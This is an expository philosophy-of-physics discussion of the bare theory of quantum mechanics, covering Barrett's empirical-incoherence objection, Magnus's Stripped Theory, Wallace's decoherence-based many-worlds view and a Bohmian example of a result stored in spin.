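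Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that rationality requires nothing beyond consistency of a person's degrees of confidence under pure self-locating uncertainty. An example is a man who learns that somebody has made an exact duplicate of him and wonders which of the two he is. Both exist, and no process put him in one body rather than the other. By contrast, someone who wakes up without a clock can base her confidence about the time on what she knows about the biological process that determined when she woke. Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, apply the point to branches. If 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, that fraction becomes a probability only when someone picks a marble, and in the many-worlds interpretation nobody picks a branch.

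Defenders can reply that the symmetry of the situation makes the selection process Adlam expects unnecessary, and that every account of objective probability has to explain why our confidence should follow it. *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) suggests that many worlds may explain this better than its rivals, because it can derive the link between probability and confidence from much weaker assumptions than classical physics needs. Adlam and Barandes answer that the principles in such derivations either conflict with the many-worlds picture or have no justification. The symmetry argument does seem to need a reason why Eve must treat equal amplitudes equally, and the amplitudes don't provide the selection process a critic might want.

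Both sides of this dispute assume that there are two Eves and that each has a definite record. The bare theory, by its definitions, has neither, so "Which of them am I?" has no answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older entry on Everett makes the general point that a straightforward account of quantum probabilities needs determinate records for the probabilities to apply to. Many worlds, unlike the bare theory, has such records, but it has no process that picks one of them. Albert and Loewer's many-minds theory adds that process.

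Eve won't notice this lack either. Suppose she has read Sebens and Carroll and been convinced. If Adam wakes her after the measurement and asks how confident she is that the result was "up", she will answer "36 percent" in both U and D. By linearity, she definitely gives that answer in the superposition too. She may bet on it at the corresponding odds, but once the bet is settled there will be no fact about whether she won.

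## Evidence, the state of the universe, and ways to change the theory

Without particular results, Eve has nothing to compare with the predictions of quantum mechanics. Albert mentioned this problem briefly in his book, and Barrett turned it into a general objection.

### A theory that removes its own evidence

Barrett (1996), in *Empirical Adequacy and the Availability of Reliable Records in Quantum Mechanics*, starts from what it takes to judge a theory. An observer needs reliable records of past results, and access to them, so that she can check them against the predictions. Barrett calls a theory empirically incoherent if it doesn't predict that observers have such records. For the bare theory, the argument goes like this:

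1. The evidence for quantum mechanics consists of particular results: this electron came out "up", the next one "down", and so on.
2. If the bare theory is true, then in nearly all of these experiments nobody recorded a particular result.
3. So if the bare theory is true, this evidence doesn't exist.
4. The bare theory takes its linear dynamics from quantum mechanics, and this evidence is why people accept the linear dynamics.
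5. So if the bare theory is true, nobody has good empirical grounds for believing it.

A theory with this fault doesn't contradict itself and, as the older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, might still be true. But if the bare theory is true, experiments don't support it. Magnus quotes Dickson's conclusion that one could hold the theory only "on pure faith".

A defender of the bare theory would have trouble finding evidence for it even in experiments whose results quantum mechanics predicts with certainty. Measuring an electron in the state (up) gives "up" even on the bare theory, and Eve's record is definite. But she first has to prepare that state, and a common way is to send the "up" and "down" parts of a beam along different paths and block the "down" path. Without collapse, this leaves each electron in a superposition of getting through and hitting the barrier,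 so Eve ends up in a superposition of seeing "up" and seeing nothing. Her reports about frequencies don't help either, since they become definite only after infinitely many measurements.

Records must also be reliable. Barrett's other example of failure is a theory that the physicist John Bell proposed as a reading of Everett. In Bell's theory, particles have definite positions at every moment, but no continuous paths connect their positions from one moment to the next. Eve's notebook always contains definite entries, but they needn't match the results she actually got.

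### Keeping the theory anyway

Magnus doesn't think empirical incoherence is decisive. People sometimes come to believe something for bad reasons and later endorse it on reflection. A bare theorist could treat the experiments like the ladder in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, which the reader throws away after climbing it.

Someone can give up the original reason for a belief if something else supports it afterwards. A mathematician who guesses a theorem because of a dream can forget the dream once she has a proof. It is hard to see what would replace the proof for the bare theory. The theory is simple and treats all measurable quantities alike, but the same would be true of a theory with the same structure and quite different forces between particles. Without recorded results, there is no reason to prefer the forces physicists use.

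One could instead lower the standard. Barrett (2015), in *Pure wave mechanics and the very idea of empirical adequacy*, suggests that physicists might renegotiate what counts as fitting the evidence if a new theory has enough other virtues, and treats Everett's case for his own theory as an example. But according to the older Stanford entry, anyone free to invent new standards of rational acceptance can make any theory acceptable. The bare theory would also have difficulty meeting Everett's lenient standard, because he found our experience in relative records, which the bare theory doesn't use. Barrett (2021), in *Situated Observation in Bohmian Mechanics*, describes a stricter standard, under which a strongly adequate theory must give a compelling explanation of what an observer within the physical world experiences.

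Many-worlds theories face a similar objection, although their observers do have records. Adlam (2015), in *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation*, argues that in a branching universe an Eve who sees "up" learns only which branch she is in. On Adlam's view, learning where one is shouldn't change one's opinion of what the whole world is like, so no result could make it rational to become more confident in many worlds.

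Defenders can reject this principle. Under a rule that the philosopher Hilary Greaves has discussed, Eve weights each branch by its squared amplitude, so results count for or against theories. Suppose she is undecided between a theory that gives the "up" branch a weight of 0.36 and a rival that gives it 0.72. Seeing "up" should leave her twice as confident in the rival as in the first theory. Adlam objects that rules of this kind can make people increasingly confident in a theory merely because the number of observers in it grows. The dispute is ongoing, and *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (2026) replies to the later paper by Adlam and Barandes. It assigns Born-rule probabilities directly to the stable records in the branches and argues that their objections do not rule this out. The bare theory is in a worse position than either side, since its Eve doesn't even learn which branch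 she is in.

### A universe that may not contain Eve

The derivation of Eve's "yes" started from a state in which she definitely existed and heard the question. Albert himself noticed that the universe is unlikely to be in such a state. If the linear dynamics has always held, every past event that could have gone more than one way has left a superposition. *The Quantum Measurement Problem* points out that chaotic processes, not just laboratory measurements, amplify tiny quantum differences into superpositions of large objects. Suppose Eve's parents met while sheltering from a storm. The weather is chaotic, so the state of the universe presumably has parts in which the storm missed them and Eve was never born.

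Write a for the amplitude of the part that contains Eve and b for the amplitude of the part that doesn't. After Adam's question, the state is

a (0.6 U + 0.8 D) (Eve says "yes") + b (there is no Eve).

"Yes" is no longer a common factor, because nobody gives an answer in the second part. The state is therefore not an eigenstate of Eve's saying "yes", and by the eigenstate link she doesn't definitely say it. It isn't an eigenstate of her existing, either. This is true for any nonzero b, however small. The newer entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, if the bare theory were true, one would most likely have no determinate beliefs at all. According to Magnus, Barrett considers this objection decisive.

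This objection is more serious than the one about evidence. The bare theory was supposed to explain Eve's apparent results as an illusion, but this objection implies that she doesn't definitely have even the illusion.

A defender can save a little of the derivation. The state above is an eigenstate of the observable for whether Eve hears the question and fails to say "yes", and its value is "no". So there is definitely no Eve who does this. But that would also be true of a universe that definitely contained no Eve, so it can't explain how anything seems to anybody.

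We could also consider only the part of the state that contains Eve. Relative to her existing and hearing the question, she does say "yes", but relative to the electron's being up, she has recorded "up". If relative facts can explain how things seem to Eve, they can explain why she seems to have seen "up", and the story about an illusion is unnecessary.

### Making beliefs definite

Magnus divides the bare theory into three claims about physics (completeness, the eigenstate link and no collapse) and one about people, which explains why they wrongly believe they saw definite outcomes. Three proposals for changing the theory all reject collapse, but they differ in what else they give up.

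Bub and colleagues deny that the quantum state is complete, and so give up the "only if" half of the link. They make belief a preferred observable, so that Eve always has a definite belief, whatever the quantum state. When the state is 0.6 U + 0.8 D, she believes "up" in 36 percent of cases and "down" in 64 percent. When she reflects on what she believes, she finds that particular belief. This answers their objection to the bare theory, that its Eve never believes she saw "up". They don't commit to a mechanism. It could be Albert and Loewer's minds, or it could be extra worlds or hidden variables, which are physical facts that the quantum state leaves out. If the extra facts also settle whether Eve exists, the part of the state without her is not a problem.

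Purists object to giving beliefs this special status, as they object to any preferred observable. Bub and colleagues answer that it may just be a fact about our world that beliefs are always definite, perhaps because a belief is an arrangement of particles in the brain, which always have definite positions.

Making belief itself the basic quantity has another drawback. *The Quantum Measurement Problem* argues that theories which write consciousness into the laws of physics give up on explaining it by what brains do, which much of neuroscience is trying to do. Choosing the positions of particles instead avoids this problem. With either choice, Bell's theory shows that definite beliefs aren't enough. The repair also needs a law that ties Eve's present beliefs to her past ones, or she will have memories that she can't trust.

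Magnus finds it odd to call such a theory a repaired bare theory, since only the absence of collapse is left of the original.

### The Stripped Theory

Magnus constructs a successor, the Stripped Theory, that keeps all three claims about physics but drops the claim about people. He argues that no state of Eve's brain can be the judgement that her result was definite, so on the Stripped Theory she never makes this judgement, not even falsely. The theory implies that the laws of nature make it impossible to believe that any measurable quantity has a definite value. Eve's words are empty when she insists that she is never in a superposition.

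This avoids the objection from the state of the universe. Someone who says she definitely exists, whatever the bare theory implies, would be making the kind of judgement that the Stripped Theory rules out.

But then nobody can believe the theory either. The eigenstate link is a claim about when quantities have definite values, and so is the statement that people can't have beliefs about this. Magnus accepts this consequence, saying that the Stripped Theory "is not a theory after all" and merely points to a resolution of the measurement problem. The Stripped Theory also handles the evidence worse than the bare theory does, because it makes Eve's statement that she got a definite result meaningless rather than false.

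Magnus leaves open whether this is a stunning discovery or a proof that quantum mechanics is incomplete. The second reading seems better. The argument for the Stripped Theory relies on a demanding view of how reliable a person must be for her words to mean anything. If that view makes the argument itself meaningless, there is good reason to drop either the view or the claim that people are only quantum systems.

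### Giving up the eigenstate link

Wallace gives up the link but keeps the quantum state as a complete description. *The Quantum Measurement Problem* argues that if the state is a real physical thing, it must have many properties that no projection operator represents and that the link therefore ignores. Examples are being an eigenstate of energy and having an average energy above 100 joules. Wallace proposes that any set of possible states defines a property, as in classical physics. Ordinary logic then applies, so "p or q" is true only if p is true or q is true.

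Wallace (2016), in *What is orthodox quantum mechanics?*, adds that physicists don't use the link. They call an object localised if its wave function is concentrated in a small region, even though it is not exactly zero anywhere else. Wave functions spread so quickly under Schrödinger's equation that, if we took the link literally, essentially every object, large or small, would be maximally indefinite in position. Eve would then have no definite location even before she measured anything.

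Without the link, Wallace can use decoherence, the suppression of interference by a system's surroundings. Suppose that air molecules bounce off Eve's notebook differently depending on what she has written. The state becomes

0.6 (U, air in state A) + 0.8 (D, air in state B).

The probability of a later event involving Eve and the electron is 0.36 times its probability starting from U, plus 0.64 times its probability starting from D, plus a term for interference between the two parts. The interference term is proportional to the overlap between A and B, which is almost zero because the air has in effect recorded what Eve wrote. Each part therefore evolves almost exactly as it would if the other weren't there.

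*The Quantum Measurement Problem* illustrates how fast this process is with a kitten in a superposition of two places a hundredth of a millimetre apart. Air destroys the interference in about 10⁻²⁶ seconds, and even the faint microwave radiation that fills space destroys it in about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds.

Wallace combines this with functionalism, the view that having a mind means having parts that do the right jobs. An observer is a pattern in the quantum state, just as a tiger is a pattern in a collection of molecules. The first part of the state contains a pattern that behaves in every way like an Eve who has recorded "up", and the second contains one that behaves like an Eve who has recorded "down". So there are two Eves, both with definite records, and each is right when she says "yes". This is a many-worlds theory in which the worlds emerge from the state rather than being basic. The newer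 Stanford entry notes that there is no simple fact about how many worlds there are, because the number depends on the level of description.

A defender of the link can answer that decoherence doesn't turn the total state into an eigenstate of either record, so a bare theorist can accept all the calculations and still say that there is one Eve with no definite record. They can add that the two Eves appear only if one also accepts functionalism and applies it to parts of a superposition. Another question, from the older Stanford entry, is how an environment could select branches for the whole universe, which has no environment. Wallace can reply that the environment needn't be external, since a system's large-scale features can decohere by interacting with its microscopic parts.

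The defender can also deny that physicists' habits settle what exists. Wallace himself says that physicists treat the state as a physical thing in some contexts and as a set of probabilities in others. This works for making predictions, but it doesn't give a consistent description of Eve.

The problem of spreading wave functions needs a different answer, such as a looser link on which a system has a definite property when its state is very close to an eigenstate. This would give Eve a definite location and, after 10,000 measurements, a definite report that the frequencies were about right. It wouldn't give her a definite result for a single electron, since 0.6 U + 0.8 D isn't close to U or to D. It also wouldn't guarantee that she exists, because the part of the universe's state without her needn't be small. The defender would again need a reason to ignore small amplitudes.

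So decoherence alone doesn't refute the bare theory, but Wallace's list of properties gives us reason to doubt the link. If we treat the quantum state as a real object, it is hard to justify a rule under which only some of its features count. Without that rule, the bare theory doesn't imply that Eve has no result.

### A result stored in spin

Albert's derivation remains useful even if one rejects the bare theory, because it also applies in theories that make some quantities definite and leave others indefinite. In such a theory, an observer who stores her results in an indefinite quantity won't notice that it is indefinite.

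The older Stanford entry gives an example from Bohm's theory, in which particles always have positions but spin is not definite in the same way. Suppose Eve's brain stores her result in the spin of one of its particles, and all the particles have the same positions whether the result is "up" or "down". The positions don't determine which result she recorded, so she has no definite record. If Adam asks whether she got a definite result, her mouth makes the same movements in both parts of the state, and she says "yes".

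Now he asks which result she got. The two answers require different mouth movements, and the particles in her mouth can follow only one of them. She therefore gives a definite answer, either "up" (with probability 0.36) or "down" (with probability 0.64). Her answer ties the spin to the positions of particles, so from then on she has a definite record. The same happens if she writes the result down or acts on it in any other way.

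The entry argues that evolution would not favour brains that store information in whatever quantity is definite, because Eve's unusual memory never causes her to fail at anything. She has a definite record by the time she needs one to act, although she will wrongly tell Adam that she knew the answer before he asked. In a real brain, the surroundings would probably interact with the spin long before anyone asked about it. The example is therefore mainly of theoretical interest, but it led Barrett to conclude in 1996 that only observers who record their results in a special way could judge whether Bohm's theory fits the evidence.
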